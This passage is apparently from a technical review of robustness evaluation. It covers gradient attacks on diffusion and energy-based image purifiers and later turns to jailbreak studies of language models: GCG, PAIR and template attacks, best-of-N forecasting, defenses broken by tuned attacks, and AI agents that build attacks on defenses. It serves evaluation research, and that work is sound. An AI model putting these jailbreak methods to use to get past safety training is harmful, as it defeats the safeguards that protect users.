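Some of the remaining robustness comes from fresh noise. Liu and colleagues attacked two diffusion purifiers, giving the attacker some or all of the random numbers the defense would use. The DDIM version draws noise only at the start, and it lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. The other version also draws noise at every cleaning step. It kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise. Lucas and colleagues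 had earlier measured 67% accuracy for DiffPure with one fixed noise pattern, but they used a weaker attack.

An attacker who knows the random draws is stronger than the white-box attacker assumed elsewhere, so these results don't lower DiffPure's score. Liu and colleagues also point out that the average gradient misses the direction that would do the most damage on a given draw. This isn't a gradient error that better code could fix, because an attacker who doesn't know the draw needs a perturbation that works across many draws.

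### Where the energy-based defense hides its slope

Hill and colleagues' energy-based defense has a different problem, because even the exact gradient can mislead an attack. To see why, take one Langevin update:

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇U(Xₖ) + τZₖ

To get its Jacobian, differentiate each term with respect to Xₖ. The first term gives the identity matrix I. The second gives the Hessian of the energy, H(Xₖ), a table of second derivatives that shows how the energy's slope for one color value changes when another color value changes. The noise Zₖ doesn't depend on the image, so the last term gives zero. The result is

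Jₖ = I − (τ²/2) H(Xₖ)

and the Jacobian of the whole purification is J₁₄₉₉ ⋯ J₁ J₀. Identity BPDA amounts to setting every Hessian to zero.

When τ²/2 is small, each Jₖ is close to the identity, but the small differences can compound over 1,500 updates. Suppose each update stretches a change to the image by 0.1% in one direction and shrinks it by 0.1% in another. After 1,500 updates, the first change is 4.5 times its original size and the second is 0.22 times, a twentyfold difference. An attacker with a limited perturbation would benefit from using the first direction, but identity BPDA treats both alike.

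#### Leaky ReLU

The original energy network uses leaky ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.05. A network built from leaky ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of images into regions. Within each region the energy is linear, so its gradient is constant and its Hessian is zero. At the borders between regions the gradient jumps, and the Hessian doesn't exist.

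Every Jₖ is therefore the identity almost everywhere, and so is their product. Du and colleagues note that PGD through the whole defense is equivalent to identity BPDA in this case. Checkpointing would take longer without changing the result.

Yet the purifier responds to changes in the image in ways this gradient misses. Suppose the image is a single number and the energy has a sharp peak at zero, falling linearly on each side. Each update moves the number 0.5 farther from the peak. Without noise, a start at 0.01 leads to 5.01 after ten updates, while a start at −0.01 leads to −5.01. Moving the start by 0.02 therefore moves the result by 10.02. But the derivative at both starting points is exactly 1, because a change too small to cross the peak shifts the result by the same amount.

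Averaging over random draws doesn't recover the missing information. Add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each update and start at 0.1. The first update moves the number to 0.6 on average, and the noise puts it on the other side of the ridge in some runs. A slightly higher start makes that less likely, so more runs get pushed upward at the second update. The average result after two updates therefore has a slope of

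1 + φ(0.6) = 1.33

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. The derivative of every single run is still 1, and so is the average of a million of them. EOT fails here for the same reason as it does with rounding, because single runs jump.

#### A model with rounded corners

Du and colleagues avoided the problem by training a new energy model with the same structure but a smooth activation function:

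s(x) = (1 − a)x + a√(x² + e²) − ae, with a = 0.49 and e = 0.01

The function's slope rises gradually from 0.02 for very negative inputs to 0.51 at zero and 1 for large positive inputs. The function still bends sharply, with a second derivative of 49 at zero and only 0.05 at 0.1. But the bend is now spread over a range of inputs, so its curvature appears in the Hessian and the chain rule can propagate it back to the input.

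They attacked this model on 510 CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps and 20 attack replicates, first using identity BPDA and then the exact gradient. They validated the final images with 50 purifications.

| Gradient | Accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.51% | 84.51% |
| Identity BPDA | 49.80% | 73.13% |
| Exact | 6.08% | 41.76% |

Both attacks used the same model, images, and numbers of steps and replicates. Restoring the Hessians lowered accuracy by 44 points under the ℓ∞ bound and 31 under the ℓ2 bound. In Hill and colleagues' scaling test on the original model, extending a BPDA attack from 50 to 1,000 steps broke only a few more images. An evaluator who repeated that test on the smooth model could easily have seen a similar plateau and taken 49.80% for a good estimate. The exact attack is slow, taking 4.5 days per experiment on the team's hardware. Identity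 BPDA is faster, but any extra steps run in the time saved would still have followed the wrong gradient.

### Does the result carry over to the original model?

Du and colleagues write that their method reduces the energy-based defense to 6.08%, compared with 54.90% in the original evaluation. The 6.08% was measured only on the retrained network, though the comparison suggests two attacks on the same model.

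An appendix compares the two models under the same kind of attack, identity BPDA with an adaptive step size. Accuracy under this attack was 55.10% for the retrained smooth model and 53.50% for the original. The retrained model is therefore not obviously a weaker version of the defense, so the original is plausibly vulnerable too. But two models can have similar accuracy under an attack that misses most of their weaknesses and still differ under a better one.

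The zero Hessian explains BPDA's failure on the original better than the other reason given in the same appendix, which is that gradients shrink as they pass through leaky ReLUs. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.05, so five such layers could shrink a gradient to about 0.0000003 of its size. Identity BPDA never sends a gradient through the energy network, so this shrinkage can't explain why it fails.

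The most direct test of the original would be a transfer attack. An evaluator could take the adversarial images from the smooth model, purify them with the original energy network and count the errors. The images already exist, and validating 510 of them at 27 seconds each would take about four hours. Du and colleagues don't report this test, and they list defenses with non-smooth activations as future work.

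The attacker could also use BPDA in its general form, running the original network on the forward pass and using the second derivatives of a smoothed leaky ReLU on the backward pass, so that the gradient accounts for the bends. This needs no retraining, but the attacker would have to tune the width of the smoothing. If it is too narrow, most runs will miss the bends, and if it is too wide, the gradient will be that of a different purifier.

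## What a single fixed attack setting hides

Hill and colleagues checked that 50 steps and 15 attack replicates were roughly enough, but only for identity BPDA on one energy-based defense. Researchers tend to reuse settings like these in other papers without repeating the tests that supported them.

### Where the common settings came from

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) attacks a new diffusion purifier with BPDA, using 50 steps and 15 replicates. These numbers match those of Hill and colleagues, though *TARO* gives no source for them. Hill and colleagues' procedure also included five restarts and a 150-draw confirmation. *TARO* reports no restarts and omits the 150-draw confirmation, and its main attack uses 20 defense replicates.

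Another common setting, 200 steps with 20 replicates, appears in Lee and Kim's 2023 evaluation of purifiers. They compared ways of computing the gradient and compared PGD with AutoAttack, but reported no tests with other numbers of steps or replicates. They also varied the number of denoising steps in the surrogate process used to attack DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 46.84% with 20 denoising steps, 50.12% with ten, and 62.93% with four. All three attacks fit the description "200 steps with 20 replicates", but their results differ by up to 16 points.

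Li and colleagues later provided support for this setting when they doubled each number in turn on DiffPure and found no clear drop. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites them when using the same setting on a purifier that works quite differently.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a package that needs no tuning. Its standard version combines four attacks. The version for random defenses runs two of them, both variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, and averages the gradient over 20 draws per step. Nie and colleagues used this version with adjoint gradients for their sweep of replicates on DiffPure, so the sweep could not reveal the error in those gradients.

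### An attack that barely lowers accuracy

With 50 steps and 15 replicates, BPDA lowered the energy-based defense's accuracy from 84.12% to 54.90%. BPDA with the same settings barely affected TARO, which cleans an image by moving it toward a target built from a diffusion model's reconstructions at several noise levels. One version, TARO-2-AA, uses two noise levels and a second network that models adversarial patterns. Its accuracy fell from 92.88% to 92.49%, a drop of about two images in 512.

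An attack that fails this completely gives almost no information about robustness. TARO-2, the version without the second network, kept 88.90% under BPDA. It kept 71.09% when Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purifier. The second test used only 128 images, and the purifier's settings may have differed, but a gap of nearly 18 points is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

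A standard package can also fail completely on a new kind of defense. The two versions of CLIPure, another purifier that optimizes the image before classifying it, originally scored 91.1% and 88.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Wesego and Rooshenas found that the evaluation had left out the second derivatives needed to differentiate through that optimization. With these restored, AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of both versions to 0.0%. AutoAttack uses whatever gradient the model's code returns, so more steps would not have exposed the mistake.

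### When the standard suite is weaker

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Lee and Kim's PGD attack with EOT left DiffPure's accuracy nearly 17 points lower than AutoAttack did. ADP, an earlier purifier that takes at most eight steps, had an even larger gap, with 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD. The gap also widened as Lee and Kim increased the noise that the purifier added.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack algorithm, since PGD ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100. But randomness probably explains part of the gap. AutoAttack stops when the model misclassifies an input, even by chance, and it may also shrink its step size too early when the loss is noisy.

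The choice of attack also changes which defense looks best. Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that cleans each image eight times with varying amounts of noise. They compared it with DiffPure and adversarially trained networks, and the results below all use the same classifier architecture.

| Defense | AutoAttack | PGD, with EOT for the purifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 63.38% | 66.01% |
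| DiffPure | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 70.47% | 55.82% |

The new purifier scores 7 points higher than the adversarially trained network under AutoAttack but 10 points lower under PGD. AutoAttack is the stronger attack on the adversarially trained network but much weaker than PGD on both purifiers, so using the same attack on every defense doesn't test them equally. Comparing the lowest valid score for each defense is fairer, and here that comparison favors adversarial training.

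### Tuning a defense against the test

Designers need an attack to choose between versions of a defense. If that attack is weak, they may choose the version whose weaknesses it is least able to find.

GDMP, the purifier that steers its output toward the input, shows how this could happen. Lee and Kim tested it without steering and with steering based on either of two similarity measures, squared pixel differences or image structure.

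| Steering | No attack | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Image structure | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

A designer who used only BPDA would see nearly equal robustness in all three rows and choose the last, which has the best accuracy on unaltered images. But the last row is by far the least robust under the stronger attack.

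Even with a strong attack, designers can overestimate robustness if they test many versions of a defense and report the best score. Dou and colleagues tested four values for the number of time steps in their main purifier, and accuracy under PGD with EOT was 49.22% at 15 steps, 51.34% at 20, 62.13% at 25 (their headline result) and 58.22% at 30. If four versions were equally robust, the best of four independent scores on 512 images would still overstate accuracy by about 2.3 points on average. The jump of nearly 11 points between 20 and 25 steps is much larger than that, so the purifier may be more robust at 25 steps, or the attack may work less well there. An evaluator could check by testing the 25-step version on adversarial images made against the 20-step one.

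Lee and Kim also searched for settings that maximized robust accuracy under their own attack. They then attacked the chosen purifier through six surrogates, which gave robust accuracies between 55.82% and 62.73%, and reported the lowest. This is a useful safeguard, although all six attacks came from the same family. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a defense against a shortened attack, and it held up against the usual EOT attack but not against their improved one.

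### Three evaluations from 2026

The table lists the main tests of three recent purifiers on CIFAR-10. All use ε = 8/255 except the DiffBreak attack, which instead limits how different the image looks. "AMRM-Pure" here means the most robust version of that method, which starts from a diffusion model trained to fill in hidden patches of an image.

| Purifier and attack | Gradient through the purifier | Steps × replicates | Images | Robust accuracy |
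|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARO-2, PGD with EOT | One-step approximation | 20 × 20 | 512 | 88.27% |
| TARO-2, BPDA with EOT | Substitute, not specified | 50 × 15 | 512 | 88.90% |
| TARO-2, AutoAttack with EOT | Full | Not stated | 128 | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA, DiffBreak's smooth changes | Not stated | 100 × 20 | 64, three trials | 90.10% |
| AMRM-Pure, PGD with EOT | Exact | 200 × 20 | 512 | 62.13% |
| AMRM-Pure, AutoAttack | Full | Not stated | 512 | 75.83% |
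| AMRM-Pure, BPDA with EOT | Substitute, not specified | Steps not stated, 20 replicates | 512 | 85.41% |
| PurSAMERE, PGD on the classifier alone | None | 20 × 1 | 10,000 | 84.17% |
| PurSAMERE, BPDA | Identity | 20 × 1 | 10,000 | 69.08% |
| PurSAMERE, BPDA | Identity | 200 × 1 | 1,000 | 67.9% |

None of the three papers reports a systematic sweep of steps, replicates or restarts.

#### TARO

Besides running a default attack, Wesego and Rooshenas checked whether a gradient-blocking part of TARO was responsible for its robustness. Removing the block lowered TARO-2's accuracy only from 88.27% to 86.51%. They also tested images made to attack another purifier and ran AutoAttack with full gradients.

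That last test casts doubt on the main results. Under the one-step approximation, TARO-2 led an earlier purifier, Score-Opt-O, by 23 points (88.27% to 64.96%). Under AutoAttack with full gradients, it trailed by four images out of 128. Wesego and Rooshenas report no full-gradient attack on TARO-3, the best version in the main test at 88.57%, and no full-gradient PGD on any version, although Lee and Kim had found PGD stronger than AutoAttack against purifiers. TARO-2-AA kept 87.50% in the full-gradient test, much more than TARO-2, so it would be the most interesting target for a longer attack.

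The purifier's settings also change with the attack. In the PGD test, TARO-2's time range starts at 0.25 and its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.41%. In the BPDA test, the range starts at 0.5 and the accuracy is 90.62%. Someone deploying a purifier can't know which attack is coming, so an evaluator should run every attack on the purifier with the same settings.

#### AMRM-Pure

Dou and colleagues ran the widest range of attacks of the three. Besides those in the table, they tried three black-box attacks, several attacks under an ℓ2 bound, and an attack designed for their purifier, AMRM-Pure. The purifier cleans an image by making the hidden patches easier to reconstruct, so they designed the attack to fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. This attack was weaker than ordinary PGD at every setting they tried.

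They acknowledge that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, but they use it to compare AMRM-Pure with adversarial training because they want an objective, comparable test. This choice of attack determines which defense ranks higher. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of house number photos.

| Data set | Best adversarially trained network, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, PGD with EOT |
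|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.35% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.65% | 40.13% | 29.91% |
| SVHN | 61.85% | 66.12% | 55.90% |

AMRM-Pure scores higher than the adversarially trained networks on all three data sets under AutoAttack, but its lowest scores are slightly below theirs on CIFAR-10 and about 6 points below on the other two. However, those networks were trained with a million extra images.

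As Dou and colleagues describe the algorithm, each cleaning step moves every color value by a fixed amount, and the sign of a gradient sets the direction. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so an exact gradient should be almost the same as identity BPDA, as with the original energy-based defense. Yet accuracy was 62.13% under the PGD attack and 85.41% under the BPDA attack. The paper doesn't explain how its attack differentiated the sign. The BPDA attack may have used fewer steps or a different substitute, which could account for some of the gap. A good next test would replace the sign with a smooth curve on the backward pass only.

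#### PurSAMERE

PurSAMERE searches near the input for an image that a generative model can reconstruct well from a noisy copy. It uses the same noise every time, and the attacker knows that noise, so one replicate is enough and chance errors can't affect the score. *PurSAMERE* also reports results on the full test set, which is rare for purifiers of this kind.

But all the white-box attacks in *PurSAMERE* use identity BPDA. Increasing the steps from 20 to 200 is also a weaker check than it looks, because the step size fell from 2 levels to 0.1. The long attack can therefore move a color value by at most 20 levels, compared with 40 for the short one. A better check would run 200 steps at several step sizes, with restarts. *PurSAMERE* also reports no attack that differentiates through the purifier and no gradient-free attack. A gradient-free attack would be particularly informative because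 the defense has no randomness to interfere with it.

*PurSAMERE*'s comparison with other purifiers is probably unfair to them. The paper lists DiffPure at 42.2% and two others at 47.7% and 37.65%, and attributes all three results to a 200-step BPDA attack with 20 replicates. Dou and colleagues attribute the same three figures to PGD with exact gradients. Their attribution is more plausible, since identity BPDA left DiffPure at about 81% in two other evaluations. If they are right, the paper compares PurSAMERE's 67.9% under a weak gradient with the other purifiers' scores under a much stronger one.

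### How precise the scores are

A small test set adds uncertainty that has nothing to do with the attack. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, which at 50% accuracy gives:

| Test images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.7 points |
| 128 | ±8.7 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

If two papers each measure about 50% on their own random set of 512 images, the difference between their scores has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.1 points. Many claimed improvements are smaller than that. Testing both defenses on the same images allows a more precise comparison if the evaluator reports which images each defense got wrong.

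The "±" in a results table often leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Lee and Kim report DiffPure's accuracy as 46.84 ± 1.44%, where 1.44 is the standard deviation over five runs on the same 512 images. This reflects the randomness of the attack and the defense, but not the choice of images, which alone contributes a standard error of 2.2 points.

### The case for a fixed setting

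Defenders have good reasons to want a standard attack. Without one, designers could test their own defense less harshly than their rivals'. Many users have also had the chance to find bugs in standard code, whereas a custom attack can introduce new errors, as when the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" exceeded its perturbation bound.

More thorough testing can also take too long to be practical. Lee and Kim estimate that one evaluation with 200 steps and 20 replicates takes almost ten days on an A100 GPU when each gradient passes through 30 runs of the diffusion network. Repeating it with 400 and 800 steps would bring the total to about 70 days.

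These are reasons to run a common attack first, but not to stop there. A standard attack makes defenses comparable only if it gets about equally close to each one's true robust accuracy, and AutoAttack clearly doesn't do so for purifiers and adversarially trained networks. Evaluators can limit the extra compute by continuing only with the images that survive the common attack, after using fresh draws to confirm that the defense fails on the others. If half the images survive, the next attack takes half the compute.

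### What a report should state

Readers can judge an attack only if they know what it did. A report on a random or non-differentiable defense should give:

- **The threat model.** This includes the perturbation bound, what the attacker knows about the randomness, and how many times the attacker may submit an image.
- **The defense.** One version should face every attack. If the designers tuned it, the report should name the attack and images they used.
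- **The search.** Readers need the loss, the number of steps, the step size and any schedule for changing it, the restarts, the attack replicates, and whether the attack averages losses, probabilities or logits.
- **The gradient.** "BPDA" should come with the substitute, and "surrogate" with its number of steps. A claim of exact gradients needs a check against ordinary differentiation on a shortened purifier, and an explanation of how the attack handles any operation whose derivative is zero or missing.
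- **The scoring.** The report should say which image the attack saves, how many fresh draws decide the result, and whether one error or a majority counts as failure.
- **The test images.** Their number and selection matter, as does an interval that includes the error from choosing them.
- **Every setting tried.** The lowest valid score should be the headline, and attacks that had no effect belong in the report too.
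- **The computation.** Running time depends on the hardware, so the number of forward and backward passes per image should accompany it.
- **The code and saved adversarial images.** With these, other researchers can verify the perturbation bound, score the images again with more draws, and test them on other versions of the defense.

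## Reporting robustness as a function of the attacker's computation

If a report gives the result and the computation of every attack, readers can plot robust accuracy against the attacker's computation. Mądry and colleagues' early results for one, seven and twenty steps give three points on such a curve. Together they show that accuracy was still falling when the test stopped, which readers couldn't tell from the twenty-step score alone.

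When evaluators have several attacks, the curve should show the lowest accuracy that any of them achieves at each budget. Evaluators can often reduce accuracy further by combining attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them, but then they have to add up the computation used by each attack. Suppose two attacks each use 1,000 gradients per image. The first breaks 40% of images, the second 35%, and the two together 50%. The combined result belongs on the curve at an average of 1,600 gradients per image, because the second attack has to run only on the 60% of images that survived the first.

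### What each unit leaves out

The shape of the curve depends on how the evaluator measures computation.

| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Attack steps | The random samples per step and the work behind each gradient |
| Gradient evaluations | The length of the purifier, and any search that uses no gradients |
| Queries (forward plus backward passes) | The size of the network |
| FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic) | Memory, and how much of the work can run in parallel |
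| Running time or money | Nothing the attacker pays for, but both change with hardware, code and prices |

One step of an attack on DiffPure with 20 replicates runs the diffusion network about 2,000 times under identity BPDA. With exact gradients and checkpointing, the same step does each of those runs twice and also backpropagates through each one. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so the exact attack needs roughly four times as many FLOPs for the same number of steps and gradients.

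### Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues study how to get the most out of a fixed number of queries. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the classifier err, whereas PGD looks for an error within a fixed ε. One run of a minimum-norm attack therefore gives an accuracy for every ε. If the smallest change found for an image is 5 levels, the image counts as broken at every bound of 5 or more.

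The attack frontier is the smallest change found by any attack in a pool that breaks each image. For example, attack A might break one image with a change of 5 levels and another with 3, while attack B needs 4 and 6. The frontier is then 4 and 3. At ε = 4, each attack alone breaks one image, and together they break both.

Running every attack in the pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues choose a smaller ensemble. To score it, they measure the area between the model's clean accuracy and its accuracy curve under the ensemble, then divide by the same area for the frontier. A score of 100% means the ensemble matches the frontier at every ε. A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack raises the average score most per added query. If 200 more queries for one attack would add 0.4 points and 100 queries for a new attack would add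 0.3, it picks the new attack. Since allocations only grow, an evaluator can stop at 4,000 queries per image and later extend the same run to 8,000 or 12,000.

The ensembles were chosen using 17 robust networks and tested on 13 others. At 12,000 queries, they scored at least as high as AutoAttack on all 13 networks under an ℓ1 bound (which limits the sum of the absolute changes), on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. The advantage is small at the single ε that AutoAttack normally uses, where the ensembles left accuracy an average of 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did under ℓ2 and 0.6 points lower under ℓ1, but 0.2 points higher under ℓ∞.

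The table gives robust accuracy for one ImageNet network, which Scionis and colleagues present as the best case for their method. AutoAttack's average number of queries per image is in brackets.

| Bound | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 40 | 34.5% (3,590) | 35.2% | 32.9% | 32.0% |
| ℓ2, 3.0 | 20.3% (2,204) | 16.8% | 15.7% | 15.5% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 53.9% (5,347) | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

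Which attack is stronger depends on the budget under ℓ1, but tripling the queries made no difference under ℓ∞. AutoAttack's query counts are lower partly because they cover only one ε and partly because it stops working on an image once it succeeds. Across the networks tested, it used roughly 200 queries per image plus another 9,500 for each image it failed to break, so on a robust network it uses nearly all its queries on those images.

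Scionis and colleagues suggest using the curves to save computation. If a new defense already has lower accuracy after 4,000 queries than an established one has after 12,000, they would reject the new one, because more queries can only lower its score. This works as long as the established defense's score is close to its true robustness, but that score is also an upper bound, and a better attack on the established defense could reverse the order.

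Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and doesn't faithfully evaluate defenses with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts, which are the defenses that need EOT or BPDA. If every attack in the pool follows the same faulty gradient, an ensemble can score close to 100% against a frontier that is far too high. Randomness makes the frontier too low, because the frontier records the smallest change that ever succeeded, even by chance. Purifiers are also slow. With DiffPure's 100 denoising steps, 12,000 queries would take about 1.2 million passes through the diffusion network for each image.

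### Counting FLOPs for attacks on language models

Attacks on language models differ from each other even more than attacks on images do, so they are harder to compare by number of steps. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared three jailbreak methods, which try to get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. GCG uses gradients to improve a string of text added to the request. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. JailBroken applies ready-made templates. After every step, another model judges whether the attack has succeeded.

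They put all three on one axis by estimating that a forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). A GCG step tests 128 candidate strings and computes one gradient, which they count as 131 forward passes. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 100-token input, that is about 183 trillion FLOPs. Generating a 250-token answer takes about 3.5 trillion.

For each budget, they plot the attack's success rate across requests against the average FLOPs used so far. They also report the computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%. The table shows this computation for a 4-billion-parameter model before and after extra safety training, measured on 200 harmful requests. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

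| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Not reached (36%) | 189.0 TFLOPs (67%) |
| PAIR | 31.3 TFLOPs (98%) | 44.8 TFLOPs (75%) |
| JailBroken | 21.2 TFLOPs (86%) | 24.5 TFLOPs (83%) |

The safety training helped against the two attacks that write ordinary prompts and hurt against the one that uses gradients. Under PAIR, the original model resists better at low budgets and the safety-trained model resists better at high budgets, so a test at a single budget could favor either.

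FLOPs can be a misleading measure of robustness when models differ in size. Reaching a 50% success rate with GCG took 20 times as many FLOPs on a 7-billion-parameter model as on one with half a billion, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more resistant. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as many FLOPs, and the attacker needed only about a third more passes. GCG's success rate after ten steps was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one, which is better evidence that the larger model is more resistant.

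The absolute values are also doubtful. The paper's formula gives 32 TFLOPs for one verdict from its 8-billion-parameter judge on about 2,000 tokens, but several of the published totals are lower. "Not reached" means only not reached within ten steps, the most any attack was given.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks require much more computation could protect a model as well as making them fail, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument for image defenses when the extra work is small. It is small here, since a GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request.

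### Predicting how many attempts an attacker needs

Some attacks repeat independent attempts until one works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts their success at large budgets from a small test.

If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, the share still unbroken would shrink by the same factor each time. In practice the easy requests break first and the hard ones remain, so progress slows down. Feng and colleagues assume that the chances vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, where all chances from 0 to 1 are equally common, the share unbroken after M attempts is 1/(M + 1). In general, for large M, it is close to

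U(M) = c · M^(−γ)

where c and γ depend on the shape of the distribution. If the evaluator has measured U after m attempts, c cancels out:

U(M) = U(m) · (m/M)^γ

Solving for the number of attempts that gives a success rate of τ, called Budget@τ, gives

Budget@τ = m · ( U(m) / (1 − τ) )^(1/γ)

For instance, if 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and γ is 0.5, a 95% success rate takes 100 · 4² = 1,600 attempts. The answer is sensitive to γ: at 0.6 it would be about 1,000 and at 0.4 it would be 3,200. (The paper's prose says that a small γ makes risk grow quickly. Its formula implies the reverse.)

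Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because a request that never broke in 100 attempts gets a chance of exactly zero. Predictions of Budget@95% from 200 attempts were less exact:

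| Attack and target | Predicted attempts | Actual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the text, Llama-3.1-8B | 466 | 484 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 382 | 320 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 197 | 223 |

The extrapolation here is short, since the largest true value is only 2.4 times the number of attempts measured, but the whole curve was still useful. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than a trained attack called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, random changes reached a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

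The same calculation could apply to an attacker who resubmits one image to a random purifier. Wang, Fu and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimate of the risk from M tries exists with fewer than M draws. Feng and colleagues get around that limit by assuming a distribution, so the accuracy of their forecast depends on that assumption. A Beta distribution implies that every request breaks eventually. If 6% of requests were unbreakable, a 95% success rate would be impossible, but the formula would still return a number. The formula also doesn't apply to PGD, where each step builds on the one before.

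### When the defender also spends more

A defender can use extra computation too, in which case there is a separate curve for each level of defense. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports such curves for models that answer questions about images. The attacker used white-box PGD on the image to force a particular wrong answer. The defender's prompt told the model to trust a written description over the image and repeated the description K times, so the model processed more text.

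The table shows the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, over four images and three questions about each. The attacks stopped at 100 steps.

| Model and bound | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Light adversarial training, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Light adversarial training, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
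| Heavy adversarial training, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, no attack on the heavily trained model succeeded within 100 steps. McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps most when the model is already robust, because such a model can still follow instructions when an attacker has altered the image.

The pattern across models is clear, but the role of computation is less clear. Two thirds of the gain in the last row comes from raising K from 0 to 1, which adds the instruction itself. Repeating the description four more times added 12.4 steps, and each average has a standard error of 8 to 10 steps.

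A defense can also slow an attack without stopping it. An attacker who needs 63 steps instead of 25 runs them once and can reuse the image, while the defender must process the longer prompt on every query. Purifiers can have the same problem. The 99 extra cleaning steps in Li and colleagues' version of DiffPure slowed the attack but did not protect more images.

### Design effort is also a resource

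These curves describe only attacks that already exist. When Du and colleagues replaced identity BPDA with exact gradients on the smooth energy-based model, accuracy fell much further than any formula fitted to the BPDA results could have predicted. The exact gradient took more FLOPs per step, but mainly it required working out how to compute it and training a model on which it would be informative.

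*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can do that kind of work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defenses, taken from their public code, and 24 defenses that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyze. An agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation bound, and has to produce adversarial images, with no limit on computation. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy without an attack.

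In the version from July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses and 79% of the exercises. An ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. Agents have since become much stronger, so current ones would probably score higher.

An earlier version, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where agents got stuck across four stages: running the defense correctly, making it differentiable, carrying out a one-step attack and extending that attack to many steps. The best agent at the time, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable operation's gradient with the sum of the input pixels. This was BPDA with a meaningless substitute, so running more steps would not have helped. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agents never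 found the right fix.

Design effort matters at least as much for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms break image defenses far more effectively than people do, but human experts routinely beat automated attacks on language models. The paper tuned and scaled several kinds of attack, including human-guided ones, and got past 12 recent defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. Automated attacks may be catching up. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods given the same number of FLOPs.

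When an agent designs the attack, evaluators can price the design effort and plot it on the same axis as the rest of the computation. The agents in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Human effort is harder to price, but evaluators can at least report how long they worked on the attack and how many versions they tried.
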